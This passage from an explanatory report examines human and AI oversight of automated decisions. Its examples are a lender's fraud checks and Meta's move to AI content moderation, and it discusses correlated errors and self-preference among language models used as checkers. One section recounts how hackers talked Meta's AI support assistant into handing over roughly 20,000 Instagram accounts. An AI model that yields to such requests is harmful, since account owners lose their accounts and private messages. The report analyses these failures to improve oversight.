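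General warnings look less promising. The professionals in the Commission's study knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but still followed it as often as the fair one. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Monash Business School quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, as saying that people need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea, but has not yet shown that it works.

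It is hard to give reviewers feedback on real loans because the outcomes arrive late or never. With planted files, the lender already knows the right answer and can tell the reviewer the same day.

#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An organisation can ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the machine's. This should reduce anchoring, and it creates a record of how often reviewers and the machine disagree. The Greek experiment gives a reason to try it, since many teachers stayed close to the 5 they had been shown. But all of them saw that grade before giving their own, so we can't tell from the experiment how much better they would have done if they hadn't seen it.

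In the Commission's study, all participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before they made any choices, and the models still influenced them. This suggests that a vague commitment is not enough to prevent such influence. The study did not try the stricter method of recording a decision on each applicant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on the machine, so a company might be tempted to drop such a step if users complained.

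Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer keeps that answer from influencing them, but it doesn't help against a forgery good enough to mislead them as well.

#### Easier correction

Beck and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will object more often if objecting takes less work. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the cases they review are bad. Suppose that with a simpler form, the share of manipulated files that the lender's reviewers catch rises by five percentage points, and the share of honest applicants they wrongly refuse rises by two.

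| | Extra manipulated files caught | Losses avoided | Extra honest applicants refused | Profit lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,390 alerts | 20 | $8,000 | 40 | $4,800 |
| Random audit of 1,000 files | 0.25 | $100 | 20 | $2,400 |

At least by this count, the simpler form is worth using for alerts but not for random audits. The lender could avoid much of the harm by making it easy to ask for a second check, while still requiring a written reason for a refusal. An honest applicant would then face a short delay instead of losing the loan.

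#### Choosing reviewers and keeping them in practice

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey on attitudes. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so a lender that hired only sceptics would have to monitor how many honest customers its staff turned away.

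Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. They also want organisations to ensure that nobody reviews an output if they would benefit from approving it. Berg and colleagues' study of loan officers, whose bonuses depended on how much they lent, shows why this matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi base their recommendations on earlier research and do not test them.

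The lender could give its reviewers unaided practice with little extra work, because it already reads about 750 files a month in its random audit. If it hid the model's score and any alerts on those files until the reviewer had decided, each of the six reviewers would read about 125 files a month without help. The lender could instead hide the scores on a random half of the audited files and plant forgeries in both halves. With 200 planted files in total, a 20-percentage-point difference in catch rates between the halves would be clear, but a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

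## Whether other models can do the watching

The lender's six reviewers can read 3,000 of its 100,000 monthly applications, and people often fail to notice a model's mistakes. A language model could read every file, apply the same instructions to each, and start looking for a new trick on the day somebody describes it. It could also compare files. In the earlier example, 200 applicants used the same forged payslip, and the random audit took about four months to expose it. A reviewer who opens one of those files sees a plausible payslip, but software that compares all the files might find about 50 copies of it in the first month.

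Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take on more of the work of finding and removing content that breaks its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). It thinks these systems suit repetitive reviews of graphic content, and also areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as scams and drug sales. Choudhury and colleagues argued the opposite about patent examination, where they wanted people involved because applicants keep changing their wording.

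Each argument can be right about a different stage of an attack. When a drug dealer first uses an innocent word for a product, working out what the word means may take information from outside the post. Once somebody knows the meaning, software can search billions of posts for the word the same day.

Software can also sometimes find a problem first. In an early test, Meta's systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving up their login details, none of which its review teams had caught. In another case, the software prevented an account takeover by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, which each look harmless alone. Meta also reports that its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These results suggest people were missing a lot, but Meta does not report how many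 scams both the people and the software missed.

### From reviewers to models at Meta

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

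Employees gave *The Guardian* a much less favourable account in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes their complaints that "skeleton teams" remain, that the software struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that some staff had already complained that Meta lacked good enough measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. These employees see failures first-hand, but they are more likely to hear about mistakes than correct decisions, so their accounts can't establish how common mistakes are.

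*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of those takedowns may have been justified, but even if none were, the increase would be compatible with Meta's figures, because the number of mistakes can rise while the error rate falls. For example, if reviewers made 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions, models with a 13% lower error rate would make 174,000 mistakes in two million decisions.

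### Wrongful removals and successful manipulation

A platform makes a wrongful removal when it takes down a post or account that broke no rule, whether or not anybody tried to mislead the platform. Manipulation can also keep up something that should be removed, such as a scam advert. Scammers don't complain when they succeed, so a count of successful appeals measures wrongful removals much better than it measures manipulation.

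Most of the disputes of autumn 2026 were about wrongful restrictions. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day blamed an AI tool that had been reading profiles and posts. The tool set off Meta's security systems because it read about four times as fast as a person, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). If the later explanation is right, the suspension was a false alarm by software that guards against automated abuse, and no human or AI reviewer had misjudged a post.

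In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted some of his posts and that its automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between candidates, which weakened Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign said it had also been treated unfairly. Whoever is right, the case provides little evidence of how many scammers get past the software.

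Manipulation can also cause a wrongful removal. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. The software may have judged the posts correctly and still punished the wrong person, because the posts alone could not show who controlled the account. Meta said its older tools had banned the five accounts that *The New York Times* asked about, so cases like this may be poor evidence about the newer models. (The newer tools have their own weaknesses: in May, hackers turned Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.)

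### What an average error rate hides

Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes is an average, and a model can do better than people on average but much worse for some users. Suppose one decision in ten concerns a language that the model handles badly:

| | Share of decisions | Reviewers wrong | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages the model handles well | 90% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Language it handles badly | 10% | 10% | 19.5% |
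| All decisions | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

A model can make 13% fewer mistakes overall while making nearly twice as many as before in one language. Meta's newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure their accuracy in each language, and the employees' complaints about nuance outside English give reason to think such uneven results could occur in practice.

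The claim that the models find 10% more violations than reviewers also leaves out how many the models miss. If reviewers found 600 of every 1,000 violations, the models would find 660 and miss 340. If reviewers found 900, the models would find 990 and miss only 10.

An average error rate can hide a model's failure to catch a new trick. Suppose the trick appears in one decision in 1,000, and people miss it 40% of the time while the model always misses it. That difference raises the model's overall error rate by only 0.06 percentage points, far less than the 1.3-point improvement in the table.

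Tests may not count some manipulation as an error, because they depend on someone knowing the right answer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If a coded advert for drugs looks innocent to both the reviewers and the model, the comparison counts the model's decision as correct.

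A manipulator can also gain more from the same error rate when one model makes all the decisions. A forged document that gets past one human reviewer may fail with the next, but if it gets past a model, copies will probably work until somebody updates the model.

### Two models with the same blind spots

An organisation might have a second model check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same manipulation attempts. Suppose each misses 10% of attempts. If their misses are independent, the second model also misses 10% of what the first one missed, so only 1% of attempts get past both. If they miss exactly the same attempts, the second model doesn't help, and 10% still get past both.

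Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the tricks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and, if the models have equal miss rates, 1 when both miss exactly the same cases. The table applies the formula to two models that each miss 10%. The middle rows use average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found by reading the internal activity of pairs of models to see which false claims each would accept.

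| Correlation | Tricks that both miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches | Chance that at least one of 30 different tricks gets past both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 3.3% | 67% | 64% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 58% | 73% |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 10% | 0% | 96% |

The last column matters when an attacker can keep trying, like the fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender. Even if the models were independent, he would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a trick that works, and at the measured correlations he would probably find one.

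### How alike the models' mistakes are

Studies have consistently found that language models' mistakes overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong on a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models in that study was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

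Larger panels therefore help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. By the same measure, ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent votes. That comparison may flatter people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

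Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, more than double what the pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

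Using a second model from another company offers limited protection. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. That share went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy often mattered more than its family.

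More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to Kim and colleagues and to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Better models can still make better checkers. If each missed only 2% of tricks and the correlation rose to 0.5, about 1% would get past both, fewer than in either of the middle rows of the table. But the second model would add less protection than the organisation might expect.

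Shared errors affect honest people too, since a second model may repeat the first one's unfair refusal. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Some of them were probably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap does not measure unfairness alone. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second model would judge an appeal independently.

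None of these studies used moderation decisions or forged loan files. Their questions came from ordinary tests, not from people trying to fool the models. The correlations could be higher for manipulation, because an attacker can look for tricks that work on many models.

### Models that favour their own writing

A model that checks text may also favour text like its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average, with a range of 0.32 to 2.94. This compares rankings of the same answers, so a model can't look biased just by writing better ones. The bias remained, and was slightly larger, when the models weren't told which model wrote each answer.

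Precise criteria do not fully solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When an output failed a requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as met if they had written the output themselves. Favouritism may not explain all of this, since a model that misunderstood a requirement when writing could misunderstand it again when checking. A panel of models from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

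Using a different model as the judge may not be enough, because Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

Writing style seems to explain at least some of models' preference for their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in style by asking ten models to judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a common list. The preference disappeared when the judges were not told which model had made each selection. It came back when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

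If style matters, people can exploit it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models preferred résumés they had written over equivalent ones written by people. An applicant who guesses which model an employer uses could therefore gain an advantage by asking it to rewrite their résumé, without becoming better at the job. The same might work for a letter to our lender or an appeal to Meta. These rewrites, like Gal's reworded abstracts, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

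### Dividing the work and checking the checker

Models suit work that depends on volume, speed or comparing many cases, while people are most useful where they can get information the models lack. Suppose the lender's first model misses 10% of forgeries. If reviewers read the files it passed and caught 60% of those forgeries, 4% would remain. A second model that catches 90% of forgeries on its own would leave about as many, 3.3% to 4.2%, because it would miss some of the same ones as the first. If calling the employer raised the reviewers' catch rate to 90%, only 1% would remain. But the reviewers can't call 100,000 employers, so the lender has to choose which files to send them.

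The lender might have two models read every file and send people the ones on which the models disagree. With 500 forgeries a month and a correlation of 0.36 between the models' errors, both would catch about 421, they would disagree on 58, and both would miss 21. Those 21 would never reach a reviewer, so the lender still needs its random audit.

The audit will be slow, however, because better models let fewer forgeries through. If reviewers recognise 60% of the forgeries they see, an audit of 750 files would expose one of these 21 about once every ten months. The lender can get an answer sooner by planting forged files, provided that people who know the fraud business design them. A language model asked to invent the forgeries might produce mostly tricks that language models already recognise.

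Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require anybody to know the right answer. The lender could ask each model whether a payslip is genuine and, separately, whether it is forged. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But a model that gives consistent but wrong answers passes this check. Gorbett and colleagues also trained software to pick out claims that two models had wrongly accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim and only about 0.65 on unfamiliar ones, so it would probably be least reliable against new tricks.

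Meta describes a similar division of labour, in which people write the rules, test and monitor the models, and make the final decision when somebody appeals against the loss of an account. Users describe something different. Constantin reports that an automated system rejected an appeal from a couple who had lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, and that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations and human review. During the election case in Brazil, Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Such a review is practical for a few campaigns, and it might have helped the couple.

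People who check a model also need judgements that don't depend on it. According to heise, Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions human reviewers made in past appeals. As models take over the reviews, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train them on or compare them against, unless it keeps people reviewing a random sample.

For now, Meta mostly checks its own work. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) include enforcement data for the second half of 2025, before the March announcement, so they can't confirm the 13% figure. To test it, outsiders would need a random sample of recent decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, with results for each language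 and type of violation. They would also need people to judge the sampled posts without seeing what the model had decided.

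## How the pressure to automate changes oversight

Many smaller organisations have the same reasons as Meta to replace reviewers with software. A learned rule can score another 100,000 cases at almost no extra cost, but every file a person reads costs money. An organisation that wants to save money will therefore ask whether the reviews are worth their cost.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a case pays when

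b × d × L > c,

where b is the chance that the case involves manipulation, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss this prevents and c is the cost of the review. Juan Mateos-Garcia's condition on Robohub, which we used earlier in simplified form, assumes that supervisors fix every error they check. Including d removes that assumption.

Suppose the online lender gives its approved loans a quick check to catch people who never intend to repay. Each check takes a reviewer six minutes and costs $5. Each of these borrowers costs the lender $2,000, including collection costs, compared with an average of $400 in the earlier examples of hidden risk. Reviewers catch 60% of them. If 0.5% of files are manipulated, a review saves the lender an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $6. The table shows the result for 10,000 files.

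| Share manipulated | Value of one review | Losses prevented | Cost of reviews | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $6.00 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.2% | $2.40 | $24,000 | $50,000 | −$26,000 |
| 2% | $24.00 | $240,000 | $50,000 | $190,000 |

The break-even share is about 0.42%, so if manipulation falls to 0.2%, a manager who looks at these figures will cut the reviews. Then a new trick spreads and the share rises to 2%. Each skipped review would have saved the lender $24, or $19 after the cost of the review. But the lender's estimate of 0.2% came from the reviews, so without them it will keep believing that figure until borrowers start to miss payments.

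### Why organisations cut reviews

At 0.5% the lender gains only $1 per review, so a small change can make the reviews unprofitable. For instance, waiting for the check may drive some honest applicants to a faster lender. If one in 100 leaves, the lender loses about $1.20 per file, because an average honest loan earns it $120. The review then costs $6.20, which is more than it saves. A 25% pay rise for reviewers would have much the same effect. Hiring more experienced reviewers doesn't necessarily help, since a reviewer who works twice as fast for three times the pay costs $7.50 per file.

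As the number of cases grows, reviewing them costs more in total, even though each review is worth as much as before. According to Robohub, one improvement to an algorithm can apply to millions of decisions, while supervisors have to check decisions one at a time. Supervision therefore takes up a growing share of an organisation's wage bill as the organisation grows. In 2017 Facebook announced that it was hiring 3,000 people to moderate content, equal to almost a fifth of its workforce at the time. YouTube limited the cost of mistakes by no longer placing adverts on videos with fewer than 10,000 views. It gave up some income but no longer had to decide which adverts suited those videos.

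A lender that doesn't want to hire may give its reviewers less time per file. Suppose halving the time cuts the cost of a review to $2.50, but reviewers then catch only 20% of manipulation. If 0.5% of files are manipulated, a review is worth $2, which is less than it costs. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. The lender might then conclude that people are bad at catching manipulation, when it hasn't given them enough time.

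Competition adds to the pressure because the savings come before the losses. A rival that drops the check saves $5 per loan immediately and can offer a lower interest rate, but its extra defaults show up months later. Until then, the lender that still checks its loans has higher costs and may lose customers.

Better models also weaken the case for review. If a new model refuses more forgeries, fewer remain among the approved loans, and each review is less likely to find one. This may be why the share fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. The lender would be right to review less if the share stayed at 0.2%, but Robohub notes that people have more reason to game an algorithm as it makes more decisions. Reviewers may also get worse as forgeries become rare, through approval fatigue and lack of practice. If they catch 40% instead of 60%, a review at the 0.2% rate is worth $1.60, which makes cutting reviews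 look even more justified.

### Repeated tricks and other people's losses

So far we have treated every manipulated file as a separate loss of $2,000. But a trick that works once will probably work again, so catching one example can prevent many more. Suppose one catch in ten is the first example of a trick that people would otherwise have used another 40 times. If the lender can block the copies, an average catch saves

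$2,000 × (1 + 0.1 × 40) = $10,000.

Even at 0.2%, a review is then worth $12. But most of this extra value comes from finding the first example, which may not require the lender to read every file. The extra value is therefore a better reason to keep some reviews than to keep all of them.

Losses to other people give a firm no such reason to keep reviewing. If a forger borrows in a real person's name, the victim may spend weeks clearing their credit record. Suppose this harm amounts to $3,000 in every case. At 0.2%, a review prevents $2.40 of losses to the lender and $3.60 of harm to victims. The $6 total exceeds the cost of the review, but a lender that counts only its own $2.40 will stop reviewing.

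Online platforms have a similar problem with scams. The EU has accused Meta of failing to protect people from scam adverts, according to Digital Journal's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026), and people who fall for these adverts lose their own money. Platforms can also pass some review work to users by asking them to report bad content. Robohub observes that this is cheap for the platform but relies on unpaid labour and requires users to see disturbing material before they can report it.

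### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce resource is no longer intelligence but people's capacity to verify the results. In their model, a firm can afford to verify a task if

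w × t / S < B,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the true outcome is known, S is the expert's experience and B is the most the firm will pay for checking. At the lender, b × d × L plays the part of B, which falls from $6 to $2.40 when manipulation becomes rarer.

The time t raises the cost because somebody carries the risk of a mistake until it comes to light. A reviewer can confirm a borrower's job by phone the same day, but may have to wait a year to learn whether the borrower repays. Experience helps an expert judge the outcome sooner, although experienced people also command higher wages. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four groups:

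| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm gains by using AI without checking its work, while other people bear part of the risk. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating, but checking still depends on people's time, so Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow. They also expect a shortage of experts, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is consistent with their concern, but it doesn't show that firms will later lack people who can check the work.

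One of their remedies is to make firms pay for the harm they cause. This raises B, and a larger B provably never reduces the share of tasks worth verifying. If our lender had to compensate identity-theft victims, its budget at the 0.2% rate would rise from $2.40 to $6, and it would keep the reviews. However, a lender that pays for missed fraud but not for unfair refusals may also start turning away honest applicants who look slightly unusual.

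The model explains why a well-run firm might knowingly check too little. It doesn't estimate how much AI work goes unchecked, and its conclusions depend on the assumption that machines improve faster than people's ability to check them. The condition also leaves out partial checking, though a lender that can't afford to read every file can still read one in 20.

### Meta's support assistant

When people lose access to a social media account, somebody has to verify that they own it, and Meta had not been good at this. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company admitted that its support hadn't always met expectations. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog that describes weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system to recover a valuable Instagram account. Without an AI assistant, many users would therefore still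 not have had a careful human reviewer.

Meta launched its assistant worldwide in March 2026. Meta said it was available at all hours and typically replied in under five seconds. It could also act on some requests itself, such as resetting a password. People locked out of their accounts could use it in certain cases in the US and Canada, and Meta planned to extend this to more countries.

Hackers then used an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Over those 44 days, the hackers took an average of about 460 accounts a day. The true total may be somewhat lower. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound, because the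 real owners may have made some of the logins.

The earlier figure of 34,000 accounts comes from internal Meta documents seen by *The New York Times*. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the hackers breached about 20,000 of those accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Short usernames can be valuable, and according to Krebs on Security, the hackers claimed the ones they took were worth over half a million dollars.

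#### Forty-four days

Meta's letter doesn't explain how the company found out, but there were public signs by 31 May. Instructions were circulating on Telegram, and that weekend hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and that of a senior Space Force official. Many people who had lost accounts earlier could have warned Meta, but victims said they had no way to reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. If an organisation automates both its decisions and the handling of complaints about them, it may lose one of its earliest signs of manipulation.

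A small random audit might have found the problem sooner. Neither official filing gives the number of recoveries the tool handled, but if it was one million over the 44 days, about 2% of them would have been thefts. If Meta had contacted the owners of 150 recovered accounts chosen at random and all had replied, it would have had a 95% chance of reaching at least one victim. With ten million recoveries, it would have needed to contact about 1,500 owners.

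#### The repair

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the password-reset links the tool had sent through the faulty route, and locked the affected accounts until their owners proved who they were. It promised to fix the failed check before relaunching the tool and to review similar systems. A spokesperson said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, though some may have only just noticed an earlier theft.

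Meta could return the victims' accounts, but it couldn't undo the hackers' access to private messages, and it doesn't know what information they viewed. According to the Maine entry, Meta notified consumers on 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery, and did not offer identity-theft protection. Some people heard earlier through password-reset notifications that Instagram reportedly sent in the first week of June, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

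Meta did not retreat from automation. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to pause one password-recovery experiment and leave every other product on. Leaving the others on could be reasonable if the fault affected only the paused tool, but Meta was still reviewing its other recovery systems when it wrote to the attorneys general.

#### Was the AI to blame?

Meta says the assistant worked as intended and the fault was in separate code that should have blocked the requests. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, responds that blocking one tactic leaves many others, and that nobody can block the whole class. He considers language-model chatbots too untrustworthy for this job.

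If Meta's account is right, repairing the check stops this attack, even if the chatbot is easy to persuade. Schneier's objection applies to any action that depends on the chatbot's judgement of who is telling the truth. Meta can reduce that risk by requiring ordinary software to verify the owner before the chatbot can act, but security then depends on that software, which is what failed here.

Human support workers might have fallen for a similar trick. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the attack to the way criminals talk support staff into handing over accounts. But Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that an automated process can repeat the same mistake around the clock. A support team that received hundreds of such requests a day might also have noticed the pattern.

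### When it is right to review less

The theft of 20,225 accounts doesn't show that Meta should have had a person approve every recovery, because waiting for a reviewer also harms the owner of a hacked account while the hacker still controls it. Meta reports that, with help from AI, its success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by more than 30% in 2025. That is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. It also came before the assistant launched worldwide and included the effects of other changes, such as better recognition of people's usual devices. Still, if automation gets many people back into their accounts, returning to slow reviews would harm some of them.

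Reviewers also wrongly refuse some honest applicants, as we saw earlier. If w is the share they refuse and P is the average profit on an honest loan, a review pays only when

b × d × L − (1 − b) × w × P > c.

If the lender's reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of honest applicants, and each wrong refusal costs $120, these mistakes cost about $1.19 per review. At a manipulation rate of 0.5%, they reduce the value of a review from $6 to $4.81, which is less than its $5 cost. If the mistakes fall mostly on applicants from one group, the reviews also make lending less fair. Robohub acknowledges that in many fields an algorithm can be preferable to people with deep-rooted biases.

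Dropping review is easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm and somebody can reverse them. If software wrongly requests a second payslip, the applicant loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly pays out a loan to a forger, the money may be gone within the hour. The lender can reduce that loss without reading more files, for example by holding a new customer's payment for a day while it waits for independent records. A delay could also help with account recovery, if anyone who recovered an account had to wait before changing its username or opening old messages. This would inconvenience honest owners too, but less than losing the account.

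Small mistakes can also add up before anybody notices. Robohub gives the example of YouTube's software placing adverts next to hate videos. One badly placed advert does little harm, but the accumulated damage became apparent only when the advertisers found out. An organisation therefore needs some way to count even minor errors.

### Exceptions, samples and totals

As organisations automate, people tend to move from approving every case to investigating exceptions, checking samples and watching totals. Meta plans to rely less on outside firms for content review and to keep people for the highest-stakes decisions, such as reports to law enforcement. The next table shows how such a change would affect the lender's whole workload, using the stricter alert setting and audit size from earlier.

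| What people examine | Work in a month | Time needed | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every case | 100,000 applications | About 33,000 hours | Good forgeries |
| Exceptions | 1,345 alerts | 224 hours | Tricks that set off no alert |
| Samples | 750 random audits | 250 hours | Most individual cases |
| Totals | Default rates, complaints and audit results | A few hours | Harm to individuals, and the cause of a change |

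If the lender stops its audits, its monthly report will still show how many loans it made and how quickly, and those figures may improve. Spatola warns that public agencies may measure speed and productivity while ignoring a long-term loss of vigilance. The lender's report should therefore include the share of randomly audited files found to be manipulated, since managers can't learn this from speed and volume.

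#### What a sample is worth

We can estimate the value of keeping a sample by using the quick $5 check again. Suppose 0.2% of files are manipulated, and the lender stops checking most of its 10,000 files a month but still checks 500 drawn at random. By the original formula, each of these checks loses money. Reviewers would expect to catch 0.6 manipulated files a month at that rate, but six if a new trick raised it to 2%. If the lender brings back full checks whenever reviewers catch three or more in a month, it has a 94% chance of doing so in the first month of the new trick, and only about a 2% chance in an ordinary month.

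The sample costs $2,500 a month and prevents about $1,200 of losses, so the lender pays a net $1,300 a month, or $15,600 a year, for the information. Without the sample, the lender might take six months to discover the trick from missed payments. Finding it after one month saves five months of avoidable losses at $190,000 each, or $950,000, so the sample is worth keeping if the chance of such a trick in any year is above about 1.6%.

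This estimate assumes that reviewers recognise the new trick as often as the old ones. If they recognise only 20% of cases, the chance that they catch three or more in a month falls to about 32%, so the lender would probably need a few months to respond.

#### Keeping a way back

A warning is useful only if the lender can act on it. If the lender has dismissed its reviewers and needs three months to hire and train new ones, it forgoes another $570,000 in the meantime. Going without the checks saves $26,000 a month, so saving that much takes almost 22 months. The lender could arrange in advance to borrow staff, or keep some reviewers on other work and have them practice regularly without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this practice to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot.

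The lender can also limit how many decisions it leaves unchecked. Catalini and colleagues propose a cap on the risk from unverified work, so that a firm can automate more only as its checking or its systems improve. Applied to manipulation, the rule might be

unchecked loans × share manipulated ≤ 200 a month.

If 0.2% of approvals are manipulated, the lender could leave all 70,000 of its monthly approvals unchecked apart from the sample, because about 140 would be manipulated, which is within the limit. If the sample shows that the share has risen to 2%, the lender could leave only 10,000 loans unchecked. It would then have to review the rest, hold them or make fewer loans until it had dealt with the manipulation.

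## What the law requires of human oversight and monitoring

A lender that counts only its own losses has little reason to keep reviews that mainly protect other people, such as victims of identity theft. Governments can require some oversight anyway. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest rules of this kind, but most of the relevant parts do not apply yet.

### What the AI Act covers, and from when

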